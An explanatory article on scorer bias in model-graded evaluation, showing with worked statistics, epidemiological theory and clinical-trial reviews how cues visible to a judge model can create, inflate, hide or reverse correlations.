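# Scorer bias in model-graded evaluation and the false correlations it produces

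## Model-graded evaluation and what it means for a grader to be blind

In model-graded evaluation, one language model grades text that another has written. Researchers use the grades to compare models and to test hypotheses about them. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a new training method makes a model's answers more cautious. She puts the same hundred medical questions to two models, one trained with the new method and one without, and has a third model score every answer for caution from 0 to 10. The grading prompt contains the question, the answer and a description of what counts as caution. It also contains a line reading "Condition: caution training" or "Condition: ordinary training", because her script copies in the whole spreadsheet row. The answers from the newly trained model score higher, but she can't tell from the scores whether those answers are more cautious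 or whether the line about training raised their scores.

The grader is whoever assigns the scores, whether a person or a model. A language model that grades is called a judge, and the model whose answers it grades is called the subject model. The example is invented, but similar studies exist. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) measured how careful language models were about claims of cause and effect. Its judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, gave each of 480 responses a single digit from 0 to 3.

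### How a judge works

A judge is an ordinary language model with a particular prompt. The researcher writes instructions and a rubric that states what each score means. A program adds the text to be graded, sends everything to the model and extracts the score from the reply. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) prints a complete judge prompt. The prompt describes the model as a careful evaluator of news summaries and names one quality to grade (coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance). It also includes the criterion for that quality, the original article and the summary. The model must reply with only a whole number from 1 to 5.

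Rubrics range from one line to several pages. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) used a five-level truthfulness scale, where 1 is a clear falsehood, 3 is a mixture of correct and incorrect content, and 5 is a fully truthful answer that does not mislead. They also told the judge to disregard style, length and tone.

The grader's reply can be a score on a scale, a pass or fail, a count of mistakes, or a choice between two texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for scoring a single response and for choosing the better of a pair. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that pairwise choice is of little use when no second response exists, or when researchers need to know how much better one response is. Anyone who wants to correlate a quality of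 the text with something else therefore tends to need scores.

Researchers use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that evaluations multiplied as AI progress sped up, and researchers looked for a way to automate the grading. In the study of causal caution, even 480 responses were too many to score by hand. Dev and colleagues found that a judge with one plain rubric sometimes matched or beat non-expert human graders while taking less than a thousandth of the time and money. Their human comparison was a small pilot, though, and they still treat expert graders as the standard.

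*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, calls automated grading "increasingly central" to how organisations measure AI. It asks evaluators to check any judge against human judgements on a representative sample. Few evaluators seem to do this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis of papers on language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies with a judge explicitly validated it against people. There is also no agreed standard for designing a judge. In their own test, judges marking answers to very hard questions as right or wrong were correct 96.5% of the time. A more detailed prompt cut the judges' leniency, the share of their errors in which they passed a wrong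 answer, by 28.9 percentage points. So a judge can be accurate overall while the direction of its remaining errors depends on the wording of the prompt.

### What the prompt can contain

UK AISI's *Model Grading* documents the judge that comes with Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The judge's prompt template has slots for the question, the answer, the criterion and the grading instructions. A random code marks the start and end of each field so that an answer cannot imitate part of the prompt. Researchers can also insert any metadata stored with each sample. If that metadata includes the experimental condition, adding one placeholder to the template would show the condition to the judge.

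The table lists what may end up in the prompt, with the caution study as the example.

| In the prompt | In the caution study | Role when the judge scores caution |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The medical question | Needed |
| Source material | A leaflet that the answer draws on | Needed if the rubric asks whether the warnings fit the facts |
| Answer key | The correct answer | Needed for scoring correctness, a cue for scoring caution |
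| Author's name | The name of the subject model | Cue |
| Experimental condition | "Caution training" | Cue |
| Earlier score | "Previous grade: 4" | Cue |
| Expected result | "Expected score: 7 to 9" | Cue |

A grader needs whatever information the rubric refers to. For example, it cannot assess whether a summary is consistent with an article without seeing the article. A cue is information shown to the grader that should not affect the score. One way to check whether a line is a cue is to imagine two identical answers whose prompts differ only in that line. If the answers deserve the same score, the line is a cue.

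The leak is the part of a score that depends on a cue rather than on the graded text. If an answer gets a 6 without the line about caution training and a 7 with it, the leak is one point. In practice, researchers average over many answers because, as UK AISI warns, a judge's grade for a borderline answer can change from one run to the next with default settings. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the ideal as "evaluation independence". It compares a plain prompt, a prompt that calls the answer a revision, and one that also adds an earlier score. An independent judge gives the same mean score under all three.

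Experimenters often add cues to a grader's prompt to measure how much they affect its scores. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) adds a sentence such as "Response 1 was written by a human author" and keeps the rest of the prompt fixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) takes eight answers to a medical question and labels each with the model that wrote it. Cues also get into prompts when no one is running an experiment on them.

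In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had nine models describe silent animations of two triangles. Judges scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles and how well it fitted the scene. The judges' prompt included the type of clip, a one-sentence account of its script, and an expected range of scores derived from the average of human viewers. The researchers then compared the models with that same human average, which they judged partly circular. When they removed the expected range and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions, the scores fell slightly and the conclusions held.

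The grader's prompt kept the clip type and the script, because the human raters in the original research had known the script too. That seems right for scoring fit, since a grader can hardly judge whether a description suits a scene without knowing what the scene was meant to show. But the amount of intention in a description can be judged from its words alone, so for that score the script seems more like a cue that could bias the grader.

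The answer key has this double character more than anything else in the table. Guerra and colleagues had judges use the five-point scale to rate answers that the researchers knew to be correct or wrong. Without the key, the correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. With the key, the gap was 3.30. The test somewhat overstates the key's benefit, since the correct answers were the benchmark's own and a judge with the key in its prompt only had to match two texts. Still, without the key the judges gave a 4 or 5 to only 73.3% of the correct answers, so they plainly needed help grading truthfulness.

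Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model hedges more when it is wrong. She has a judge model score each answer for hedging, then correlates the scores with whether the answer was wrong. She needs the answer key to determine which answers were wrong, but if the key is also in the judge's prompt, the judge may give wrong answers higher hedging scores than their wording warrants. This can produce a correlation even if the model hedges equally on right and wrong answers.

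### Blind to what

A grader is blind to a fact, such as the condition or the author, if nobody has told the grader that fact, and unblinded to it if the grader has it while scoring. The word "blind" means little unless the fact is named. Zhang and colleagues decline to call their set-up "double-blind" because their judges knew the type of clip, though not the name of the model behind each description. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) is a good example of naming the facts. Its human raters were blind to the model that had helped produce each text, the experimental condition of the participant who submitted it, and the scores a judge had already given. They knew the general aims of the project.

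A grader who is blind to one fact about a response may still know others. To check the judge in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, the author scored 50 responses without seeing the judge's scores. All 50 came from a single model in a single condition, so the author could not be blind to the condition.

A judge can be blind even when the researchers know whose work it is grading. In one run from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 grades a selection of story constraints, and GPT-5.5 is recorded as the model that made it. The prompt contains the rubric, a scale from 1 to 7 and the selection, but not the author's name.

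Blinding can also be partial. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, removes model and company names from everything its judges receive, and withholds the cost per token because that would identify the company. The judges can still see writing style, and the benchmark treats its effect as something to measure. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) makes the stronger claim that knowledge of the condition cannot bias its judge, because the judge receives only the prompt and the response. That follows only if the response does not reveal the condition. In that study, the condition was which other requests a server had processed in the same batch, which a reader would struggle to guess from the text, but caution training might be much easier to guess.

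Some authors use "blind" differently. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) calls a judge "blind" when it lacks the source material, or the problem that a worked solution is meant to solve. Such a judge is missing information it needs for grading, whereas withholding the subject model's name removes nothing needed to apply the rubric.

"Unblinded" describes what the grader could see, and is not by itself evidence of bias. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested how misleading text affects models that answer questions about images. When the researchers re-scored 1,799 answers with a judge blind to the text condition, the average changed by only 0.8 percentage points.

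### The grader's expectations and the experimenter's

Around 1904 a German horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer and 6% when the questioner did not. The horse was reacting to small changes in the questioner's posture as the taps neared the right number. Observers counted the taps correctly, and a grader blind to the answers would have recorded the same number, because the questioner's expectation had changed what the horse did.

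Scorer bias occurs when the grader's expectation changes the score without changing the subject's behaviour. With human graders, it is hard to tell whether an expectation changed the score alone or the behaviour too. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode randomly labelled rats "maze-bright" or "maze-dull" and gave them to students, who recorded faster times for the "bright" rats. The students may have treated those rats differently, or they may have stopped the watch sooner.

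Written answers make it easy to separate the two effects, since the text is finished before the judge gets it. Guerra and colleagues measured both in one experiment. Models answered a question, read the views of six simulated peers and answered again. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, support for a particular wrong answer rose from 14.2% without peers to 32.6% after all six had endorsed it, so the models' answers had changed. Judges then rated the same revised answers with and without the peers' remarks in the prompt. Any difference between those ratings came from the judge, and only that difference is scorer bias. One judge rated answers higher when the visible peers were right and lower when they were wrong, while four others did the reverse.

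When the grader is a model, "expectation" means that the score measurably depends on a cue about what the result ought to be. Using the term does not imply anything about whether the model believes or wants anything. Researchers can test for expectation by changing the cue and checking whether the scores change.

### Correlation, p-values and false positives

Two measured quantities are correlated when they vary together. The usual coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no linear relation. Suppose four answers from the newly trained model score 6, 7, 7 and 8 for caution, and four from the ordinary model score 3, 4, 4 and 5. If the researcher codes the new training as 1 and the ordinary training as 0, the correlation between training and caution score is *r* = 0.90.

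A correlation test measures how easily chance could have produced a pattern. If training had nothing to do with the scores, the labels "new" and "ordinary" might as well have been assigned at random. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight answers "new", and only two of them, the actual assignment and its reverse, give a gap between the groups as large as the one she found. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme when no relation exists, here 2 in 70, or about 0.03. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. When no relation exists, a significant result is a false positive, and a sound test at that threshold produces one at most about 5% of the time.

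Now suppose the two models' answers were equally cautious. Both sets would have scored 3, 4, 4 and 5 without the line about training, but the words "caution training" led the judge to add three points to each of the new model's answers. The scores are again 6, 7, 7 and 8 against 3, 4, 4 and 5. The correlation is still 0.90 and the p-value still 0.03, because the test addresses only whether the labels could have matched the scores by chance, not whether the labels influenced the judge. Collecting more answers would make the p-value smaller but wouldn't remove the three-point bias.

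## How a grader's knowledge creates a correlation, with numbers

If a judge added three points on a ten-point scale to every answer from one model, a researcher would probably notice. A much smaller bias is harder to spot but can still produce a significant correlation.

Suppose the researcher has 100 versions of a model, each with a different amount of caution training, and a judge scores one answer from each. The training does nothing, so the true correlation between training and caution is zero. The judge's prompt includes the amount of training each version had. Let X be this amount, measured in standard deviations from its average, so that X has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and its square is the variance.

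The judge's grade G has three parts:

G = Q + bX + e

Q is the caution in the answer itself, e is random grading error, and bX is the leak. Q and e are independent of each other and of X, and their variances add up to 1, so the grades would have a standard deviation of 1 if the judge were blind to the training. The size of the leak is b, which is how much the grade rises when the training stated in the prompt rises by one standard deviation.

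A correlation is the covariance of two quantities, which measures how much they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Q and e add nothing to the covariance of X and G, because neither varies with X. The leak adds b times the variance of X, which is just b. The variance of G is 1 + b², since the variances of independent parts add up and bX has a variance of b². X has a standard deviation of 1, so:

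r = b / √(1 + b²)

If b is 0.3, then r is 0.3/√1.09, or about 0.29. The numerator doesn't depend on how cautious the answers are, so the whole correlation comes from one line in the prompt.

### From a gap between groups to a correlation

Researchers compare two conditions more often than they compare 100 amounts of training. They then usually report Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, give the conversion for two groups of equal size:

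r = d / √(d² + 4)

In the example, 30 men and 30 women differ in average height by *d* = 0.86, which corresponds to *r* = 0.40. Testing the difference between the averages gives the same p-value as testing the correlation, so it doesn't matter which one a researcher reports.

In the grading case, X is +1 for the new training and −1 for the ordinary training. With groups of equal size, X again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The leak raises one group's grades by b and lowers the other's by b, so the group means differ by 2b. The standard deviation within each group is 1, so *d* = 2b. Converting *d* to a correlation gives b/√(1 + b²), the same formula as before.

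Suppose a judge scores caution from 0 to 10, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of two points. A leak of b = 0.1 then makes the groups' average scores differ by 0.4 points, and a leak of b = 0.3 makes them differ by 1.2 points.

### How often the false correlation is significant

The table shows how often a test at the 0.05 threshold gives a false positive when the judge can see X and the true correlation is still zero.

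| Leak (b) | Gap between two equal groups (*d*) | False correlation (*r*) | 50 answers | 100 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 11% | 17% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 28% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 53% | 83% | 99% |

The percentages use a standard approximation, in which the inverse hyperbolic tangent of a sample correlation roughly follows a normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of answers. For b = 0.2, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the correlation is 0.199. With 100 answers the standard error is 0.102, so the expected result lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is the threshold for significance, and about half of all samples land beyond it. The percentages assume that X varies continuously, like the amount of training. If X instead splits the answers into two equal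 groups, they change by no more than about two percentage points.

False positives caused by a leak nearly all point in the direction of the leak, while ordinary ones point in either direction equally often, so a leak makes a false result more likely to replicate. Suppose two teams study the same useless training with 100 answers each. If both judges are blind to the training, the chance that both teams find a significant effect in the same direction is about 1 in 800. If both use a prompt with a leak of b = 0.3, the chance is about 69%. Their agreement then looks like strong confirmation, although the second team has only repeated the first team's mistake.

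### More answers and repeated grading

As the number of graded answers, n, increases, the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Dick and colleagues explain, so the test statistic for a fixed effect grows roughly with √n. They are writing about real effects too small to matter, but the same arithmetic applies to an effect the grader created. With 1,000 answers, even a leak of b = 0.1 gives a significant result 88% of the time. A leak half that size, or 0.2 points on the caution scale above, does so more than half the time once there are about 1,550 answers.

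Confidence intervals become misleading in the same way. For a correlation of *r* = 0.29, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.53 with 50 answers and from 0.25 to 0.33 with 2,000. The larger sample narrows the interval around the false correlation and moves its lower end further from the true value of zero.

Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, summed up a similar problem in opinion polling as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In his example, American voters' willingness to report a preference for Donald Trump was very slightly related to the preference itself, so survey answers from 2.3 million people would have been no more accurate than those from a true random sample of about 400. The bias came from who answered rather than how the answers were graded, but in both cases a larger sample reduces only the random error.

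A common remedy for an inconsistent judge is to run it several times on each answer and average the scores. When there is a leak, this makes the false correlation larger. Suppose that Q and e each have a variance of 0.5, and that e is fresh random error in every run. Averaging k runs reduces the variance of the error to 0.5/k. The leak is the same in every run, so averaging doesn't reduce it:

r = b / √(0.5 + 0.5/k + b²)

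With b = 0.3, the false correlation is 0.29 with one run, 0.36 with five and 0.375 with ten, and it approaches 0.39 as more runs are added. In a study of 100 answers, going from one run to ten raises the chance of a false positive from 83% to 97%. Using a more consistent judge also increases the false correlation, so high agreement between a judge's repeated scores doesn't protect against a leak.

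The average grade contains the average leak, so averaging different judges helps only if their leaks differ. If four judges have b = 0.3, adding a fifth with b = −0.3 lowers the panel's leak from 0.3 to 0.18. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the number of votes in a jury mattered less than how much the judges' errors depended on each other.

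*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) uses a simple model that shows what those results imply for a leak, although neither result is about cues in particular. The model treats each judge's score as the sum of the true quality, a factor common to all the judges, and that judge's own error. Averaging the scores of enough judges removes their separate errors and leaves the quality and the common factor. If every judge reads the same line about caution training and responds to it similarly, the leak is part of the common factor.

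### Real effects that a leak inflates, hides or reverses

So far the training has done nothing. Now suppose that it works slightly, and that a judge blind to the training would produce grades that correlate with X at 0.20. Call this correlation ρ. An unblinded judge adds bX to the same grades. The covariance becomes ρ + b. The variance becomes 1 + 2ρb + b², with an extra term because the leak and the blind grade now vary together. The correlation is therefore:

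r = (ρ + b) / √(1 + 2ρb + b²)

With ρ = 0.20 and b = 0.3, this is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. The researcher is right that the training works, but she greatly overestimates its effect. Training appears to account for 21% of the variance in the unblinded judge's grades, when it would account for only 4% in a blind judge's. Later work that relied on the larger figure would probably use too few answers to detect the real effect.

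The leak can also run against the real effect. A judge that sees "extensive caution training" might apply a stricter standard and give the answers lower caution scores. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment with simulated peers, four of the five judges shifted their scores in the direction opposite to the cue. If b is −0.2, the leak cancels the real correlation of 0.20, and the test comes out significant only 5% of the time, however many answers the researcher collects. With b = −0.3 the correlation becomes −0.10, and with b = −0.5 it becomes −0.29. The researcher would then conclude that the training makes models less cautious when it makes them more cautious. Small real effects are the easiest to reverse, because the leak only has to exceed ρ in size.

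*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a pass/fail judge makes an improvement look like a decline. A company changes its customer-support model, and the share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the old model's good replies and 5% of its bad ones, for an overall pass rate of 58.55%. It still passes 5% of the new model's bad replies, but only 87% of the good ones, perhaps because they are written in a different style. The overall pass rate therefore falls by 0.25 percentage points to 58.30%, even though the share of good replies rose by 2 points.

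If the judge had been equally accurate on both models, it would have reported an improvement of 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction. Schultzberg also considers a real improvement of 1.6 points. With 1,000 tasks for each model, the same three-point difference in the judge's accuracy makes the new model look worse 58% of the time. Much of that is due to chance, which would have little effect with 100,000 tasks for each model. The new model would then look worse about 99% of the time.

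A judge can distort a comparison this badly and still be accurate overall. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of an adverse event. The true effect was 1.0 in log-odds. The paper compared three imaginary annotators who read each record and marked whether the event had occurred.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
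|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closer to the truth than one of the accurate annotators and about as close as the other. The two accurate annotators erred in opposite directions, so a researcher choosing between them by accuracy could not have known which error she would get.

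The same miss rates can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose 40% of patients have the event whichever drug they take. An annotator that misses 25% of events with the new drug and 1% with the old would record rates of 30% and 39.6%, so the new drug would appear safer. The annotator that flips labels at random would record 43% for both.

### One grader scoring both variables

A grader can create a correlation even if nobody tells it the value of X. Suppose the researcher has one judge score every answer for both clarity and accuracy, to find out whether clearer answers are also more accurate. The two qualities are actually unrelated, and a perfect grader's scores for each would have a variance of 1. But the judge forms an overall impression of each answer, perhaps from its fluency, and this impression raises or lowers both scores. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and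 researchers have measured it in both model judges and people.

Write A for the clarity score without the impression, B for the accuracy score without it, and H for the impression. The judge reports A + H and B + H. If H has a variance of 0.25 and is independent of A and B, the covariance of the two reported scores is 0.25, because H is all they share. Each reported score has a variance of 1.25. The correlation is therefore:

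r = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20

The impression accounts for only a fifth of the variance in each score, but with 200 answers the correlation is significant about 81% of the time.

If the true correlation between the two qualities is ρ, the reported correlation is (ρ + 0.25)/1.25. A true correlation of 0.20 is reported as 0.36, −0.25 as 0, and −0.10 as +0.12. In the last case, a researcher could conclude that clearer answers tend to be more accurate when they actually tend to be slightly less accurate.

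Repeated grading helps only if the grader forms a new impression at random in each run, so that averaging reduces H along with the other noise. An impression that comes from something stable in the text, such as fluency, returns in every run and doesn't average out. In that case, if half the variance of A and half that of B is random error, averaging removes that error and raises the false correlation from 0.20 towards 0.25/0.75, or 0.33.

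Blinding the judge to the condition would not prevent this, because the impression comes from the answer itself. The problem is that the researcher took both measurements from the same source.

### Differential and dependent error

Epidemiologists studied both problems long before anyone used language models as graders. They often have to relate a poorly measured exposure, such as a drug or a diet, to a poorly measured disease. *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (Hernán and Cole, 2009) classifies the errors by their causes. Its main example is a study of whether statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, damage the liver.

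Error in one variable is differential when it depends on the true value of the other. If doctors suspect that statins harm the liver, they may monitor patients on statins more closely and so find more liver damage in them. The drug then affects how much liver damage is recorded, even if it causes none. A judge that sees the condition while scoring caution makes the same kind of error, because its grade includes an error, bX, that depends on X.

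Differential error can also occur in the other direction, when the outcome affects the measurement of the exposure. If researchers studying dementia ask patients which drugs they took, the disease affects the patients' answers. The hedging study described earlier has the same problem if the judge sees the answer key.

Errors in two variables are dependent when they share a cause. Hernán and Cole's example is a telephone interview that asks people about their drugs and their liver problems. Someone with a poor memory will make mistakes about both. When one judge scores both clarity and accuracy, the shared cause is the judge's overall impression.

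Both kinds of error can occur together. Suppose the researcher's spreadsheet lists the wrong condition for some answers, and the judge sees that label. The label biases the grade whether or not it is correct, so each mistake in the recorded condition also causes a mistake in the grade. This dependence on the label is also why re-grading the same answers with shuffled labels can expose the bias. The table shows which of the four combinations of errors can create a correlation between two unrelated variables.

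| Type of error | Example in grading | Can it create a correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and nondifferential | Scores vary at random from run to run | No |
| Independent and differential | The judge sees the correct condition while scoring caution | Yes |
| Dependent and nondifferential | One impression affects the scores for clarity and accuracy | Yes |
| Dependent and differential | The judge sees a condition label that is sometimes wrong, and the researcher analyses the same label | Yes |

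Hernán and Cole's classification identifies the source of a bias but not its size. To find the size, a researcher has to measure b or the variance of H.

### Errors that leave the correlation alone or weaken it

Some errors have little effect on a correlation. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, the average is wrong but the correlation stays the same. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) shows this with simulated data. A systematic error in the predictor that kept the observations in the same order changed the regression line's intercept but left its slope essentially unchanged at 0.49.

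Scoring errors bias a correlation with X when they differ with X. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, prove this for language models that stand in for people in experiments, and the same algebra applies to judges. Suppose a model's scores are too high by δ/2 in one group and too low by δ/2 in another group of equal size. If the first group is coded 1 and the second 0, the covariance between group and error is δ/4 and the variance of the group variable is 1/4, so the estimated difference between the groups is too high by δ. The average error over both groups is zero, so a researcher who checked only whether the judge was too generous on average would miss the problem.

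Hullman and colleagues also describe a model by Perkowski that separates errors belonging to an individual from errors belonging to a condition. If the same simulated person appears in both conditions, that person's error cancels out in the comparison, but the condition's error does not. The same applies when a researcher asks two models the same questions. If the judge grades certain questions harshly, it does so for both models, and the effect cancels. If it responds to the words "caution training", which appear for only one model, the effect remains in the comparison.

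Independent random error weakens a correlation. Suppose X correlates at 0.40 with Q, the actual caution in the answers, and random error makes up half the variance of the grades. X then correlates with the grades at 0.28. If the true correlation is zero, random error leaves it at zero on average.

Noise in each variable weakens the observed correlation. Schultzberg gives the example of a company that has tested many product changes, each with both a judge and real users. The true squared correlation between the two sets of effects is 0.6. Real differences make up 80% of the variance in the judge's results and 50% of the variance in the users' results, and the rest is noise. The company therefore observes a squared correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24.

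This is the origin of the rule of thumb in epidemiology that measurement error usually makes associations look weaker, so an association that shows up despite the error is probably real. The rule is reasonable when errors are independent and nondifferential. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* repeats it but lists exceptions, including studies that take both the exposure and the disease from the same questionnaire. A researcher who takes two scores from the same judge is in much the same position.

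The rule also doesn't hold when errors are only nearly nondifferential. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which a slight departure makes the error strengthen an association instead of weakening it. A judge is unlikely to be exactly as accurate on one model's answers as on another's, so a researcher can't assume that her estimate is too low just because most of the judge's errors look random. Some measured cue effects are also large enough to make that assumption hard to defend. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that cues about prestige shifted models' annotations by 12 to 13 points, and concluded that errors of this kind can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship.

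Hernán and Cole point out that even independent, nondifferential error can reverse a trend when the measured value rises and then falls as the true value increases. Suppose a judge's caution score goes up with each warning in an answer until there are five, then goes down because the judge treats further warnings as clutter. If the new training raises the typical number of warnings from five to nine, the more cautious model gets the lower score. A judge blind to the condition, with no cues to it, would make the same mistake.

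## Blinded and unblinded assessors in clinical trials

Measuring a leak directly requires two grades of the same thing, one from a grader who knows the experimental condition and one from a grader who doesn't. Dozens of clinical trials have assessed patients this way, and they provide the best evidence on human graders.

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to either the treatment being tested or a placebo or usual care. The grader in a trial is called an assessor, and a blinded assessor doesn't know which treatment the patient received. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes blinding from allocation concealment, which hides the next patient's group from the people enrolling patients. Concealment helps keep the groups alike at the start of a trial, but it can't stop an assessor from later scoring them differently.

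### Two assessors for the same patients

Trials with blinded assessors usually differ from trials without them in other ways too, such as their patients, doctors and standard of care. Patients who know they are getting the new drug may also feel better or take better care of themselves. When a blinded and an unblinded assessor score the same patients in the same trial, these factors are the same for both, so if the unblinded assessor finds a larger treatment effect, the extra effect comes from the assessment. In the notation used earlier, the blinded assessor reports Q + e and the unblinded one reports Q + bX + e, so comparing their results isolates the leak.

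This works only if the assessors differ in nothing except what they know. In practice, one may be a nurse and the other a physician, or one may look at a wound and the other at a photograph of it. In a live examination, an unblinded assessor might also change the patient's behaviour along with the score, for example by encouraging the patient to walk a little further, much as the questioner's posture affected Clever Hans.

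The best-known example is a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, which Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues analysed in *The impact of blinding on the results* (1994). One group received the steroid prednisone and infusions of cyclophosphamide, an immune-suppressing drug. A second group took both drugs and had weekly plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood. The third had sham plasma exchange and placebo medication. A blinded and an unblinded neurologist both examined the patient at every assessment. Neither treatment was better than placebo by the blinded neurologists' scores, but plasma exchange had a significant benefit by the unblinded neurologists' scores.

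If the trial had used only unblinded neurologists, it could have reported a false positive. But Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, warn against relying on this one trial, because the apparent benefit was inconsistent over time and occurred with only one of the two treatments. They searched for every trial with both blinded and unblinded assessors to find out how large the bias typically is.

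### Three reviews of trials with both kinds of assessor

The 2012 review covers binary outcomes, such as whether a wound has healed. Suppose 100 patients get a new dressing and 100 get the usual one. The blinded assessor counts 40 unhealed wounds with the new dressing and 50 with the usual one. The odds of failure are 40 to 60, or 0.67, with the new dressing and 50 to 50, or 1, with the usual one, so the odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 1, or 0.67. An odds ratio below 1 favours the new dressing. The unblinded assessor counts 30 and 50 unhealed wounds, for an odds ratio of 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios is 0.43 divided by 0.67, or 0.64. Here, a value of 1 would mean that knowing the treatment made no difference to the estimated effect.

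Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled 21 trials with 4,391 patients. The average ratio was also 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which they describe as a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio. If a new dressing had no effect and half the wounds in each group failed to heal, an unblinded assessor with this average bias would record failure in about 39% of wounds with the new dressing and 50% with the usual one.

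A second review by the same group covers rating scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness. Across 16 trials, unblinded assessors' estimates of the difference between the group averages favoured the treatment by 0.23 standard deviations more than blinded assessors' estimates did. For a treatment with no effect, that corresponds to a false correlation of about 0.11, by the conversion given earlier. In trials of 200 patients, a bias of this size would produce a significant result more than a third of the time. Monaghan and colleagues put the exaggeration at 68% of the effect that blinded assessors found. The percentage is so large partly because the treatments had modest effects.

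The third review, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, concerns how long patients go before something happens, such as their disease getting worse. Researchers compare the groups' hazards, meaning the rate at which the event occurs among patients who have not yet had it. Dividing the unblinded assessors' hazard ratio by the blinded assessors' gives a ratio of hazard ratios. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, list the results of all three reviews:

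| Type of outcome | Measure | No bias | Average result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Ratio of odds ratios | 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Rating scale | Difference in standard deviations | 0 | −0.23 | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| Time to event | Ratio of hazard ratios | 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

The time-to-event result of 0.73 leaves out a set of unusual trials that compared two ways of giving the same drug for an eye infection, by mouth (the experimental treatment) and into a vein (the control). Their ratio of hazard ratios was 1.33, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.82, so any bias probably favoured the control. Perhaps the assessors expected the intravenous drug to work better. Keeping these trials separate is defensible, because averaging biases in opposite directions would hide both, but the 0.73 depends on that decision. In the 2012 review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues kept a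 similar trial in the main analysis. Reversing its direction would have changed their estimate from 0.64 to 0.57.

The blinded and unblinded assessments in these trials often differed in more than whether the assessor knew the treatment. The 2012 review checked for five other problems, including a long gap between the two assessments and a different type of assessor, and none of the 21 trials was free of all five. The reviewers judged this from copies of the trial reports with any comparison of the two assessors blanked out, to keep their judgments fair. The problems didn't clearly affect the result, although with so few trials only a large effect would have been detectable.

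### How few patients it takes

The unblinded assessors in the 2012 review were more lenient than the blinded assessors with all patients, and especially with those who had received the new treatment. In the treatment groups they recorded 421 failures, 35% fewer than the 649 recorded by the blinded assessors. In the control groups they recorded 563, 18% fewer than the blinded assessors' 686. Equal leniency would have had little effect on the comparison, so most of the bias came from the difference between these two percentages.

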